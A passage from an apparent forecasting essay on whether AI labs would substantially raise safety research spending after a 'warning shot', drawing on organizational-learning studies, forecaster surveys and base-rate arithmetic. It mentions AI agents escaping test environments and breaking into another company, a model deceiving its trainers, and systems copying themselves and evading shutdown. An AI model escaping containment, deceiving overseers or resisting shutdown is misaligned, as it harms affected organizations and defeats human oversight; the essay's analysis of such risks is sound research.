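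The same chapter contains a better sample, which it uses for another purpose. Between 1996 and 2009, companies drilling in the Gulf of Mexico lost control of a well 79 times. BP and its subsidiaries had five of these accidents. Each accident was a warning that a larger one could happen, and some caused fires or deaths, but almost none is famous. Nobody seems to have recorded how often the companies expanded their safety staff afterwards. If they had done so after 8 of the 79 accidents, the rate would be about 10%, but a study that included those 8 and only 8 of the others would estimate it at 50%.

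The table also overrepresents organizations whose reforms collapsed. Boeing, BP and NASA are famous partly because they failed twice, while a company that made modest improvements and never had another accident would not appear. The table therefore probably overstates the size of first responses and understates how long reforms last.

The typical AI warning shot may look more like one of the 79 losses of well control than like Deepwater Horizon. Most containment failures will harm few people, and engineers will fix them within days. The Hugging Face incident was an exception because it hit another company and Congress got involved. Forecasts based on the famous cases are likely to greatly overestimate how strongly a lab will respond to an incident it discloses in a paragraph of a technical report.

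## What studies find about learning after failures and near misses

Statistical studies can avoid much of the bias that comes from relying on famous cases, because researchers can count every failure in an industry, including forgotten ones. But most of these studies measure whether an organization has fewer accidents afterwards, and only a few measure hiring or spending. None measures the share of research devoted to safety, though a study of drug companies comes fairly close.

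### Rocket launches

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai tested whether organizations learn more from failure or from success. They studied rocket launches, which have clear outcomes and fail fairly often. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the sample covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, including 426 failures. Madsen and Desai used a regression to predict each launch's chance of failing from the organization's earlier record. Past failures lowered that chance, but past successes had no similar effect.

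They also estimated that after a year, organizations still had 89% of the knowledge they had gained from failures, but only 34% of what they had gained from successes. If knowledge kept fading at these rates, half of it would be gone in about six years for failures and eight months for successes.

The six-year figure gives only limited support for the sixth link in the chain from incident to budget, which requires the change to last, because knowledge can outlast the spending that produced it. Once engineers have redesigned a faulty valve, for example, the rocket stays safer even if the company then halves the team.

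Organizations learned poorly from small failures and near misses. In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during launch, and NASA barely investigated because the mission succeeded. Damage from the same kind of foam loss destroyed Columbia the next year, and the investigators recommended 29 changes.

### Learning that appears in random data

Bennett and Snyder give a reason to doubt such results in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*. Many studies, including Madsen and Desai's, predict the next outcome from running totals of past successes and past failures. Bennett and Snyder applied this method to 1,000 random outcomes, each with a 1% chance of failure, so no learning was possible. In the regression, past failures still appeared to make another failure less likely. When they repeated the exercise with new random data, about half of the results were statistically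 significant, compared with the 5% that a sound test would give.

The attempts an organization makes after its third failure, up to and including its fourth, are by definition a run of successes that ends in a failure. The failure therefore always comes when the count of past successes is at its highest in that run. The same is true of the run before every other failure, so past successes look harmful in the regression. But the overall failure rate isn't rising, so the regression offsets this apparent harm with an apparent benefit from past failures, which looks just like learning.

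Bennett and Snyder then applied the usual method to real data on liver transplants in the United States. Deaths within a day of surgery seemed to make later deaths at the same hospital less likely, but the effect was only about half as large as in random data. Using a sounder method on about 111,600 transplants, they found that the next patient after a death had about a 70% higher risk than usual of dying within a day, perhaps because something such as an overstretched team affected both operations. Deaths further back had no clear effect in either direction.

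Bennett and Snyder acknowledge that this doesn't show rocket makers learned nothing. Their sounder method also looks only at the next ten transplants, so it could miss a hospital that reorganised its surgery over two years. But the 89% figure comes from the suspect kind of model, so the six-year estimate is hard to rely on. Field researchers were already more sceptical. Bennett and Snyder quote Amy Edmondson, who asked executives what share of failures in their organisations deserved blame. They usually said 2% to 5%, but admitted that their organisations treated 70% to 90% as blameworthy. Staff who expect blame report less, which weakens the first link, getting word to leaders.

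### Airline accidents, and whose they were

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied 310 US airlines that had a total of 1,346 accidents and lesser incidents from 1983 to 1997. They used each airline's accidents and incidents over the previous three years to predict its rate per 100,000 departures in a given year, controlling for the airline's size, age and profits.

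The number of past events made little difference. An airline with about five more recent events than another (one standard deviation) later had about 0.2 fewer events per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of 4.1. The variety of causes mattered more. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted causes into 23 categories and scored variety as −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of causes in each category. An accident whose causes all fall into one category scores 0, and one with four causes in four categories scores 1.39. One standard deviation more variety within individual events was associated with 0.88 fewer later events per 100,000 departures, about a fifth of the average. One standard deviation more variety across an airline's events was associated with 1.66 fewer, or two-fifths of the average, but airlines with more events also tend to have more varied ones, so the effects of number and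 variety are hard to separate.

Haunschild and Sullivan think varied causes stop managers from simply blaming the pilot. An executive told them about an airline that had two accidents in one year, one after a pilot took off without removing ice and the other after mechanics forgot to replace engine covers. The airline didn't see that its pressure for on-time departures had contributed to both until it compared them. Airlines whose past accidents had more varied causes also had fewer pilot errors later.

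This makes the third link, in which people trace a failure to the AI's behaviour and the lab's training, slightly more likely to hold. The Hugging Face incident had many causes, from missed alerts to rewards for getting around obstacles, so OpenAI could not easily blame one software flaw. But having had more errors of one type did not reduce airlines' later errors of that type, except in accidents with a single cause. That is some evidence against the idea that a series of similar containment failures will eventually push a lab to do more than make repairs.

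Overall, airlines with more severe past events had more events later, probably in part because dangerous airlines have worse accidents. Airlines that flew few types of aircraft, however, had fewer events after severe ones, while those with mixed fleets had more. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a worse incident will always bring a better response.

Airlines with few aircraft types improved after varied failures of their own, whereas airlines with mixed fleets improved as the whole industry gained experience. By analogy, Google DeepMind, as part of a large and varied company, might respond less to its own incidents than Anthropic would. But operating several types of aircraft is very different from running several types of business, and industry experience here includes better technology and new rules as well as other airlines' accidents.

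*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) tests more directly whose failures lead to improvement. It compared each airline with itself over time, using data from 1990 to 2007, and found that airlines improved after other airlines' accidents as well as after their own. This makes the stricter version of the forecast question, in which a second lab must also double its safety share, seem more plausible. However, federal investigators publish the causes of airline accidents, where competitors can read them, while a lab trying to learn from a rival's incident has to rely mostly on what the rival chooses to disclose.

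### Drug companies that swing towards safety and back

In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler later developed a theory from NASA's two shuttle disasters and tested it on every company that introduced an approved drug in the United States between 1997 and 2004. Polidoro writes in *Never Again… Until Next Time* that there were 146 such companies and that a third of them had a serious drug error in that period. After an error, companies tested their drugs more and published more articles on new clinical trials, but applied for significantly fewer patents.

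This study is the most useful of the group for a forecast about labs. Patents and clinical trials both come out of research, so the result suggests that a serious failure can move research itself towards safety, as the fifth link requires. The drop in patents suggests that some of the resources for this came from work on new products.

But patents and articles are only a rough measure of budgets. A company can publish more about its trials without running many more of them, and a failed drug may leave it with less money to invent others. Regulators can also require further trials of a drug that turns out to be dangerous, whereas nobody can yet require a similar study from an AI lab whose model has misbehaved.

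The swing towards safety weakened over time. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study examines why organizations repeat big mistakes* (2016) attributes such forgetting to staff turnover, reorganizations, new executives and long periods without a serious error. Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?* adds that the press moves on, and that early success in preventing a repeat creates a false sense of security. If so, effective containment could make a lab lose interest in alignment sooner. After a year without another escape, the lab may conclude that it has solved the problem, even if its models would still escape given the chance.

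### Near misses that people count as successes

Most AI warning shots will do little harm, so it matters how people interpret a failure that could have been much worse. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager. In one version the manager's mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third only luck prevented failure. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both higher than the manager whose mission failed.

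In further experiments, people who knew of an earlier near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. Those who knew felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. This matters for the fourth link, in which leaders decide that their safety research is inadequate. Leaders could read an accurate report on a near miss, accept its figures and still feel reassured.

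A near miss justifies some reassurance. Suppose a lab's leaders think it equally likely that an escape by one of their models has a 20% or a 2% chance of causing a disaster, for an average of 11%. If a model escapes and no disaster follows, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the 20% case from 50% to 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.98), or about 45%, and the average risk per escape falls to about 10%. The leaders should therefore hardly change their estimate of the danger of each escape, but they should raise their estimate of the total risk, because they have just learned that their models do escape.

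Near misses can make people more cautious as well as less. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. They found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses respectively, and says the difference often depends on whether the story draws attention to the harm that nearly followed.

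A forecaster can therefore learn something from the wording of a lab's incident report. A report encourages a more worried interpretation if it explains what the agents could have done with their access than if it mainly praises the safeguards that eventually worked. However, the participants in these experiments made hypothetical choices on their own, whereas a lab's leaders argue with colleagues who may see the same event differently.

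Data from real organizations show a similar split, with airlines improving after near misses that involved obvious danger but not after others. Madsen explains in Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* that for airlines to learn from a near miss, it has to fall into a recognised category that people know has caused accidents before. The release also describes a month of surveillance at four airports, during which aircraft in Atlanta came within three seconds of a possible collision 21 times without colliding. We can't tell from these data alone whether Atlanta was dangerous or its controllers were skilful.

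Before July 2026, there was no known victim of an AI agent reaching the internet without permission. The Hugging Face break-in probably changed that, so labs may respond more strongly to similar escapes from now on. They may not respond more strongly to other kinds of failure, such as a model deceiving its testers, because no comparable accident has yet shown people what harm those can cause.

In another study of NASA, described in BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, Madsen and colleagues found that people there recognised more near misses when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency. A lab whose leaders already care about safety would then be more likely both to notice a warning and to act on it, which is another reason not to treat those two steps as independent.

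### Hiring and spending after data breaches

Studies of data breaches come closer to measuring resources, because they track what companies buy and whom they try to hire. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data* (2022) compares changes in job postings at companies that had a breach with changes over the same period at companies that did not. After a breach, companies advertised more jobs in cybersecurity, but also in public relations and law. Public scrutiny made them more likely to hire people who could fix the underlying problem.

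The finding on scrutiny supports the second link, in which people who can put pressure on the leaders learn of the incident. It also fits the OpenAI case, where the most detailed disclosures followed outside pressure. But even if incidents led to much more hiring in security, that would be weak evidence that a warning shot would lead to more safety research.

*The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, by Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, made a similar comparison for companies hit by ransomware. It found little difference in the breadth of security portfolios between these companies and similar ones. The two results are compatible because a company can hire people to run its existing tools better, or spend more on each tool, without using a wider range of tools.

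Companies may cut research after a failure. Researchers at Warwick Business School studied 41 listed US companies after data breaches that were reported in the press. CIO Australia's *Firms pay CEOs more, shareholders less in wake of data breach* reports that these companies cut investment in research and development and were no more likely than others to dismiss their chief executives. The result is tentative because the sample is small, and most of the companies' research presumably had nothing to do with security. If an AI lab made similar cuts, the effect on the share of its resources going to safety would depend on whether it cut safety research or other work.

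### How fast the effect fades

Only the rocket and airline studies support even a rough estimate of how quickly the effects of a failure fade. Haunschild and Sullivan tried several ways of discounting old accidents. The best fit gave full weight to accidents from the previous year, two-thirds to those from the year before, one-third to those from the year before that, and none to older ones. The alternatives gave broadly similar results, so three years is only a rough estimate of how long an accident's influence lasts. The drug study also found fading but gave no comparable figure.

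Even slow fading makes a lasting doubling harder to achieve. Suppose a lab raises its safety share from 6% after an incident, and the increase shrinks by a third over the following year, as in the airline pattern. The share would have to peak at 15% to still be 12% at the end of that year, because the increase of 9 percentage points would shrink to 6. If the increase shrank by 11%, as knowledge did in the rocket study, a peak of about 12.7% would be enough. These peaks are only illustrations, because safety budgets may shrink faster or slower than the lessons of accidents fade.

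### Applying the findings to AI labs

Accident rates can fall without any change in budgets, as when an airline rewrites a checklist. They can also stay high after a large increase in spending if the company spends the money badly. Evidence of learning is therefore weak evidence of a large reallocation, and a failure to learn doesn't rule one out. The drug and breach studies avoid this problem by measuring resources, but those resources differ from the ones in the forecast.

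Regulation probably makes the older industries look more responsive than labs would be, because some of what looks like learning by an airline or a drug company may be compliance with an order. The effect of age is less clear. The airlines in the study were 17 years old on average, while OpenAI dates from 2015 and Anthropic from 2021. Young companies have fewer settled routines to change, but they also reorganise often and hire many new people, which are among the suggested reasons companies forget what they have learned.

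The incident records that Popchanovska and colleagues collected in 2026 could support a similar study of AI developers. Researchers would have to match each incident to its developer and compare that developer's job postings before and after, as the breach study did. Postings are public, so the study would not need a lab's cooperation. But it would miss staff whom a lab moves from other teams, and OpenAI's main reported response to the Hugging Face incident was to redirect existing staff.

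## What forecasters have estimated, and what conditional questions can show

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how likely a lab is to double the share of its resources that goes to safety research after a warning shot. People have instead estimated the chance that AI research would stop after a disaster, the chance that a warning shot would save humanity, and how much a warning shot would change their own fears. Some of these numbers are easy to mistake for P(R|W), so it matters what each person was forecasting.

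### A disaster with someone to blame

*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed if a lab causes a major disaster*, a 2022 LessWrong post, argues that Three Mile Island is a better guide than COVID-19 to how people would respond to an AI disaster. Governments still neglect pandemics after COVID-19 killed millions of people, and a common argument holds that an AI disaster would change just as little. Three Mile Island caused no confirmed deaths, but the author says the regulation that followed made new US reactors too expensive to build. The author's explanation is that the public could punish the nuclear industry but had nobody to punish for a disease. If journalists could pin millions of deaths on a technology company, the author expects the company to close at least all its AI research and Congress to create a regulator like the one for drugs.

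One commenter listed other differences between the two cases, including that the anti-nuclear movement was already large in 1979 and that a country can prevent meltdowns at home without anyone else's help. The author admitted that this was a better explanation than the post's. The commenter expected a large AI disaster to bring strong regulation but doubted that a small one would, and thought small ones were more likely.

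In a related discussion, another commenter gave estimates for the optimistic view, imagining a disaster that kills at least a million people, immediately and graphically, in or near the developed world. The commenter gave a chance of more than 75% that nearly all seriously dangerous AI work would then stop for at least a month, and more than 50% that it would stop for at least a year. A sceptic who expected no such halt offered a $20 bet. The commenter saw little point in betting formally, because a disaster that would settle the bet was unlikely in the next 30 years.

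These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that everyone can see AI was to blame. A critic of the LessWrong post imagined a nuclear warhead exploding in a city. Some experts say an AI hacked the controls, while others suspect terrorists or an accident. A year later there is a fairly convincing case that an AI was responsible, but the disaster is no longer news. To use invented numbers, if people clearly attribute 40% of such disasters to AI, and work stops after 75% of those and 20% of the rest, the overall chance of a halt is 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 20% = 42%.

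Even if a halt were certain, that would be little evidence about safety budgets, because safety research might stop too. The containment failures of 2026 were far less deadly than this, so neither percentage applies to them.

### Doubts that a warning shot would change the course

In early 2021, Nate Soares of MIRI advised people worried about AI to treat the response to COVID-19 as a practice run. Gain-of-function research can make viruses more dangerous. If governments would not ban it after a pandemic had killed millions, he did not expect them to restrain AI, which has far more money behind it. He later judged that the practice run had achieved almost nothing.

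The LessWrong post answers that US virus labs escaped regulation because COVID-19 did not come from one of them. An AI lab whose own model caused a disaster would have no such excuse. The US government also did eventually act, though very slowly. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, gave estimates in 2022 and warned that they were unstable guesses. He defined a warning shot as an AI disaster about as sudden as the attacks of September 11, 2001, and at least a tenth as shocking and deadly. He put the chance of one ever happening at 12%. He then imagined one in 2023, in a world where AI would match human abilities in 2050 and humanity had a 1% chance of a good outcome. He gave an 85% chance that the warning shot would make no major difference, a 12% chance that it would make things a lot worse,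 and a 3% chance that it would make them a lot better.

Bensinger argued that after a warning shot, the strictest rules might fall on the most careful researchers, and frightened governments could lock in bad policies. Researchers who resented the new rules might turn against safety work altogether. A disaster could also convince people that AI is powerful and worth investing in. He also argued that good outcomes depend on getting many things right at once, and that a warning shot might at best correct one of them, the "level of fear".

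This argument is much weaker for a lab's budget. Surviving advanced AI may well require many things to go right, but a lab's leaders can double the share spent on safety with one decision, and they already employ people who have projects waiting. Bensinger's 3% is therefore compatible with a much higher P(R|W). His worry about misdirected effort still applies, because frightened leaders could spend the money on the wrong things.

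Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, objects to relying on warning shots at all. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, she argues that a disaster only works as a warning for people who are ready to understand it. It has to give them evidence they already know would show that AI is dangerous, in a form they recognise quickly, and suggest what to do next. ChatGPT served as a warning for Elmore, who had long thought about what it would mean for a computer to talk so well. She left her job in another field and started PauseAI US within months.

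Elmore's most relevant example for labs is an experiment in which an Anthropic model behaved deceptively during training. She says people in AI safety had agreed beforehand that such a result would be a reason to shut everything down. When it came, experts argued about whether it was what they had meant, and the opportunity to act passed.

Some readers replied that Elmore was attacking a weak version of the idea. Political scientists have long studied "focusing events", shocks that open a brief window for new policy. Someone who expects such windows would prepare proposals and build relationships with officials in advance. Elmore agreed with this advice and saw no conflict with her post, so the two sides disagree less than the title suggests. Lab leaders, unlike the general public, have heard the arguments about AI risk many times. This makes Elmore's first condition easier to meet, although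 experts who had also heard those arguments still argued over the Anthropic experiment.

### Lifland's 0.66%

Eli Lifland, the forecaster who later proposed audited disclosures of compute, produced the most explicit calculation. He asked how likely it was that one or more warning shots would tip the outcome from doom to a flourishing future, supposing that doom would follow without them. He wrote the estimate quickly and called the numbers very rough:

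1. At least one warning shot happens: 75%.
2. The AI safety community has a good plan for responding: 50%.
3. It has enough influence to get the plan carried out: 35%.
4. The plan tips the outcome from doom to flourishing: 5%.

Multiplying gives 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.0066, or 0.66%. Lifland thought this was fairly high for something that might make a difference to AI risk.

His quantity is far narrower than P(R|W). It includes the chance that no warning shot happens, counts only responses that one community plans, and requires those responses to save the world. Removing the probability of a warning shot, which P(R|W) takes as given, leaves about 0.9%. Also removing the requirement that the response save the world leaves 0.50 × 0.35 = 17.5%, the chance that the community has a good plan and gets it carried out. This is the part of the calculation closest to a lab's response, but it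 is still a different outcome, because the plan might be a treaty that leaves lab budgets alone, and a lab might expand its safety research without an outside plan.

Lifland's 75% for the first step is also far higher than Bensinger's 12%. Much of the gap probably comes from their definitions, because Lifland did not require mass destruction.

| Forecaster | Event | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
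| Commenter | AI plainly kills at least a million people | Nearly all dangerous AI work stops for a month | Over 75% |
| Commenter | The same | The work stops for a year | Over 50% |
| Bensinger | A sudden, deadly AI disaster in 2023 | Humanity's prospects become much better | 3% |
| Bensinger | The same | Humanity's prospects become much worse | 12% |
| Lifland | Any warning shot, including the chance that none happens | Humanity flourishes instead of meeting its doom | 0.66% |

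### Two groups of forecasters and their conditional answers

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked about warning shots more systematically. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the 22 participants. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other specialists. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and two domain experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

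The main question was whether AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. Participants also estimated how likely various events were to happen by 2030, and how likely the outcome in the main question would be if each one did.

From those answers, the researchers calculated the risk if the event did not happen. Suppose someone puts the overall risk at 20%, the chance of the event at 35% and the risk if it happens at 28%. The event accounts for 0.35 × 28% = 9.8 percentage points of the overall risk. The other 10.2 points come from the 65% of cases without the event, so the risk in those cases is 10.2% / 0.65, or about 15.7%.

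The same arithmetic can show when a forecaster's answers contradict each other. If a forecaster gives a warning shot a 40% chance, and a large reallocation a 20% chance after one, their overall probability of a large reallocation must be at least 8%, so an answer of 5% would be inconsistent. Of the study's 647 sets of answers, the researchers dropped only six as incoherent and seven more as implausible.

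Two of the events were warning shots. In the first, an AI system causes more than 10,000 deaths or more than $10 billion of damage within three days. In the second, "escalating warning shots", a disaster kills at least 10,000 people or does at least $1 billion of damage, and is followed within three years by another at least ten times as large. Participants spent about ten minutes on each question, then about an hour on a second version of the question about escalating warning shots.

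| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of the event | Risk by 2100 if it happens | Risk by 2100 if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single warning shot, ten minutes | Concerned | 17% | 32% | 22% |
| | Sceptics | 3% | 0.25% | 0.10% |
| Escalating warning shots, ten minutes | Concerned | 9% | 37% | 23% |
| | Sceptics | 0.2% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Escalating warning shots, one hour | Concerned | 5% | 17% | 23% |
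| | Sceptics | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.10% |

All the figures are medians, which the researchers took separately for each column, so a row need not match any one person's views.

When the concerned group had ten minutes to answer the escalating question, its members thought two disasters would be a sign of greater danger, but after an hour they thought the risk would be lower if the disasters happened than if they did not. The institute later attributed the lower figure mostly to the reaction such disasters might provoke from governments, AI leaders and the public. The researchers had also clarified during the project which events would count, so the extra time may not be the only cause of the change.

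The sceptics became more worried in both versions, and their risk estimate rose thirteenfold in the longer one. They generally expected society to respond well to early signs of harm, so two growing disasters would have proved them wrong about society's response as well as the technology.

Neither group forecast a lab's safety budget, but some participants discussed safety efforts. One sceptic wrote that if evaluators found AI systems able to copy themselves, gather resources and evade shutdown, people would probably "ramp up alignment and guardrail efforts". A concerned participant called the leading labs reckless and complained that they did not take even straightforward safety measures. Rosenberg and colleagues list the adequacy of society's response among the main sources of disagreement between the groups.

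The question closest to a lab's own decision was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it showed power-seeking behaviour, such as hacking on its own initiative. The concerned group put this at 30% and the sceptics at 5%. These are joint probabilities that the behaviour occurs and that developers respond this way. A lab could also destroy one model without spending any more on research.

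People may also picture different events when they read the same question. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous might imagine a model resisting attempts to shut it down, while a sceptic might imagine an incident that barely meets the criteria. Forecasters asked about "a containment failure" could be thinking of anything from one unauthorised web search to the Hugging Face break-in.

The institute's other study, *Conditional trees*, drew on interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters to write 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how informative the questions were. Scores are percentages of the information someone would get from knowing for certain whether AI would cause extinction. The top question, about large-scale deaths from AI followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.3%. One about AI systems taking away people's freedoms, for example by freezing the assets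 of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, scored 3.6%. Another, about developers having to disable a power-seeking AI, scored 1.6%. It makes sense that the top question includes the response, since failing to act on a disaster is evidence about people as well as AI.

A reader noticed that the experts in this study seemed to think extinction was more than twice as likely if an asset-freezing warning shot happened, and asked why they didn't expect the event to make people more careful. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. Those experts might also have thought the event would provoke little reaction or be hard to recover from.

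These answers don't show whether warning shots raise or lower the risk. Someone whose estimate rises from 22% to 32% may simply think that a warning shot would reveal how dangerous AI already was. One concerned participant put the risk at 60%, but would lower it to 3% if evaluators found that AI systems could copy themselves and evade shutdown. Although this participant did not consider those abilities safe, they thought that testers would be unlikely to let a system demonstrate them openly, and that a system that did so without causing a catastrophe was probably aligned.

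### How a conditional market works

In a conditional market, traders could bet on a question these studies did not cover, which is whether a lab would make a large reallocation if it confirmed a containment failure in 2027. Suppose a share costs 30 cents. If the lab confirms a failure and makes the reallocation, the share pays $1. If the lab confirms a failure but does not make the reallocation, the buyer loses the 30 cents. If the lab does not confirm a failure in 2027, the market cancels the trade and refunds the money.

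The buyer can gain or lose only if the condition holds, so the expected profit in dollars is P(W) × (P(R|W) − 0.30). This is positive whenever P(R|W) is above 30%, however likely the failure is. Traders who think P(R|W) is higher than the price will buy, and those who think it is lower will sell, so the price should settle near their collective estimate of P(R|W). Leo Gao's question on Manifold did not refund trades if no suitable event happened, so its price also included the chance of that outcome.

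Refunds reduce the expected profit from correcting a bad price. If P(W) is 5% and a trader knows the right price is 40 cents, a share bought at 30 cents earns 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 cents on average. The same 30 cents in a savings account at 4% would earn 1.2 cents in a year. Markets on unlikely warning shots may therefore attract few careful traders, and their prices could stay wrong for a long time.

### Why the price is not a causal effect

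Even a perfectly accurate price can mislead someone who wants to know what effect a warning shot would have. In an example with invented numbers, there are 1,000 possible versions of the next two years at one lab. The lab is careful in 500 of them and careless in the other 500. A warning shot happens in 50 of the careful versions and 250 of the careless ones.

| | Versions | Large reallocations | Rate |
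|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, warning shot | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Careful, no warning shot | 450 | 135 | 30% |
| Careless, warning shot | 250 | 30 | 12% |
| Careless, no warning shot | 250 | 5 | 2% |
| All with a warning shot | 300 | 50 | 17% |
| All without one | 700 | 140 | 20% |

Suppose a warning shot raises the chance of a large reallocation to safety research by 10 percentage points, whether the lab is careful or careless. Suppose also that five-sixths of warning shots happen when the lab is careless, and that a careless lab seldom reallocates anything. A market conditional on a warning shot could then trade at 17 cents, and one conditional on no warning shot at 20 cents. Subtracting one price from the other would wrongly imply that warning shots make labs slightly less likely to move resources into safety research.

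Both prices are still correct answers to the markets' questions. Separate markets for labs with good and poor monitoring would bring the difference between the prices closer to the causal effect, if traders could tell before the incident which labs had good monitoring. Some bias would remain, because labs with similar monitoring can still differ in ways that affect both their incidents and their budgets.

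Comparing incidents that differ mainly by luck might also help. Two agents might escape in much the same way, but one reaches a company that publicly discloses the incident and the other reaches an abandoned server. If labs responded more strongly to the first kind of escape, that would be fairly good evidence that publicity matters. But luck would rarely be the only difference, because a more capable agent may be more likely to reach a well-defended company.

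### How well forecasters have done on AI

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark would be 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

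The Forecasting Research Institute's older forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In 2022, its superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and its experts expected this in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The adversarial collaboration asked whether AI would solve one of a short list of famous mathematical problems by 2030. The concerned group put the chance at 10%, lower than the sceptics' 20%. OpenAI's agents solved one of the problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026.

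This record is a good reason to distrust low estimates of the chance that AI will soon be able to do something dangerous, including the sceptics' 3% for a single warning shot by 2030. It is much weaker evidence about P(R|W), which depends on what executives do with their budgets. Forecasters who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics could still be right about how executives would respond, or could overestimate how much they would move into safety research.

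Forecasts about institutions may even have erred the other way. During the 2023 project, six concerned participants lowered their estimates of existential risk, and three of them cited growing government and public attention to AI. The concerned group also gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment by 2030, while the sceptics gave 10%. Three and a half years later, the White House accord is still voluntary. The question remains open, but the sceptics' estimate looks better so far.

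Company leaders have the best information about their own budgets and did fairly well in Todd's scoring. But they have reasons to exaggerate how much they will spend on safety, and OpenAI's 20% pledge in 2023 shows how far a company can fall short of its promise. Their forecasts of AI progress are therefore probably more trustworthy than their forecasts of their own safety spending.

Forecasters have the strongest general record on questions that resolve within about two years, though Rosenberg and colleagues note that most of the evidence comes from geopolitics. A question that opens just after an incident and asks about the next 12 months fits within that range. A question asked today about an incident in 2029 falls outside it, and the forecaster would first have to guess what the labs, their models and their budgets will look like by then.

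## Turning the evidence into a probability with a stated uncertainty

Suppose that during 2027 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI confirms that one of its AI systems left a test environment without permission or broke into another organization's computers. The calculation below gives about a 10% chance that the lab will at least double its safety share within 12 months and keep it there for 12 more. The calculation uses data on 12 past cases, which include two qualified doublings, and the public record of what OpenAI did in 2026. Most of the other inputs are judgement.

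### Step 1: a base rate from past cases

Of the 12 industrial cases, two are a qualified yes (Microsoft and Facebook) and ten are unknown. How to count the unknowns is a judgement. Counting all ten as a no is harsh but defensible, because a company that had doubled its safety effort would have had good reason to announce it, as Facebook did.

Two out of 12 is 17%, and a beta distribution can show how uncertain that estimate is. It spreads probability over every possible value of an unknown rate *p* between 0 and 1. The density at *p* is proportional to *p*^(α−1) × (1−*p*)^(β−1), where α and β are positive numbers that set the distribution's shape. The mean is α/(α+β). As *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) explains, Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α+*r*, β+*f*) after *r* successes and *f* failures.

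The usual neutral starting point is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which counts as half a success and half a failure. Adding the cases gives Beta(2.5, 10.5), with a mean of 2.5/13, or 19%. The 90% interval, which leaves out 5% of the probability at each end, runs from 5% to 39%. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) describes intervals of this type.

Another common starting point is Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate as equally likely. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* warns that it can pull small samples too far towards 50%, but here it would only raise the mean from 19% to 21%. *On the Estimation of Confidence Intervals for Binomial Population Proportions in Astronomy* (2010) found that the two starting points perform almost identically unless the true rate is very close to 0% or 100%.

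The cases with unknown outcomes matter far more. Dropping them leaves two successes in two cases and a mean of 83%, which is hard to believe for a group that includes BP and Boeing. Each unknown that turned out to be a success would add 1/13, or nearly 8 percentage points, to the 19%.

The 12 cases are also famous. If there were two similar but forgotten incidents for each of them, and only one of those 24 companies doubled its safety share, there would be 3 successes in 36 cases, and the mean would fall from 19% to 9%. This assumes that a company that doubled was 2.2 times as likely to end up in the table as one that did not (2 out of 3, against 10 out of 33).

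The interval also narrows, to between 3% and 18%, but this precision is false because 24 of the 36 cases are invented. A forecaster can keep the lower rate and avoid the false precision by scaling the counts back to the 12 real cases, which turns 3 in 36 into 1 in 12. The mean is then 12%, and the interval is 1% to 28%.

| How the forecaster counts | Successes | Mean | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
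| Unknowns count as no | 2 of 12 | 19% | 5% to 39% |
| Unknowns dropped | 2 of 2 | 83% | 43% to almost 100% |
| 24 forgotten incidents added | 3 of 36 | 9% | 3% to 18% |
| The same, scaled back to 12 cases | 1 of 12 | 12% | 1% to 28% |

Microsoft's two-month halt would have failed the requirement that the change last a year. Removing it and adding the forgotten incidents would give about 9%. The forecast uses 12% instead because some of the ten unknowns may have been doublings, which would raise the estimate.

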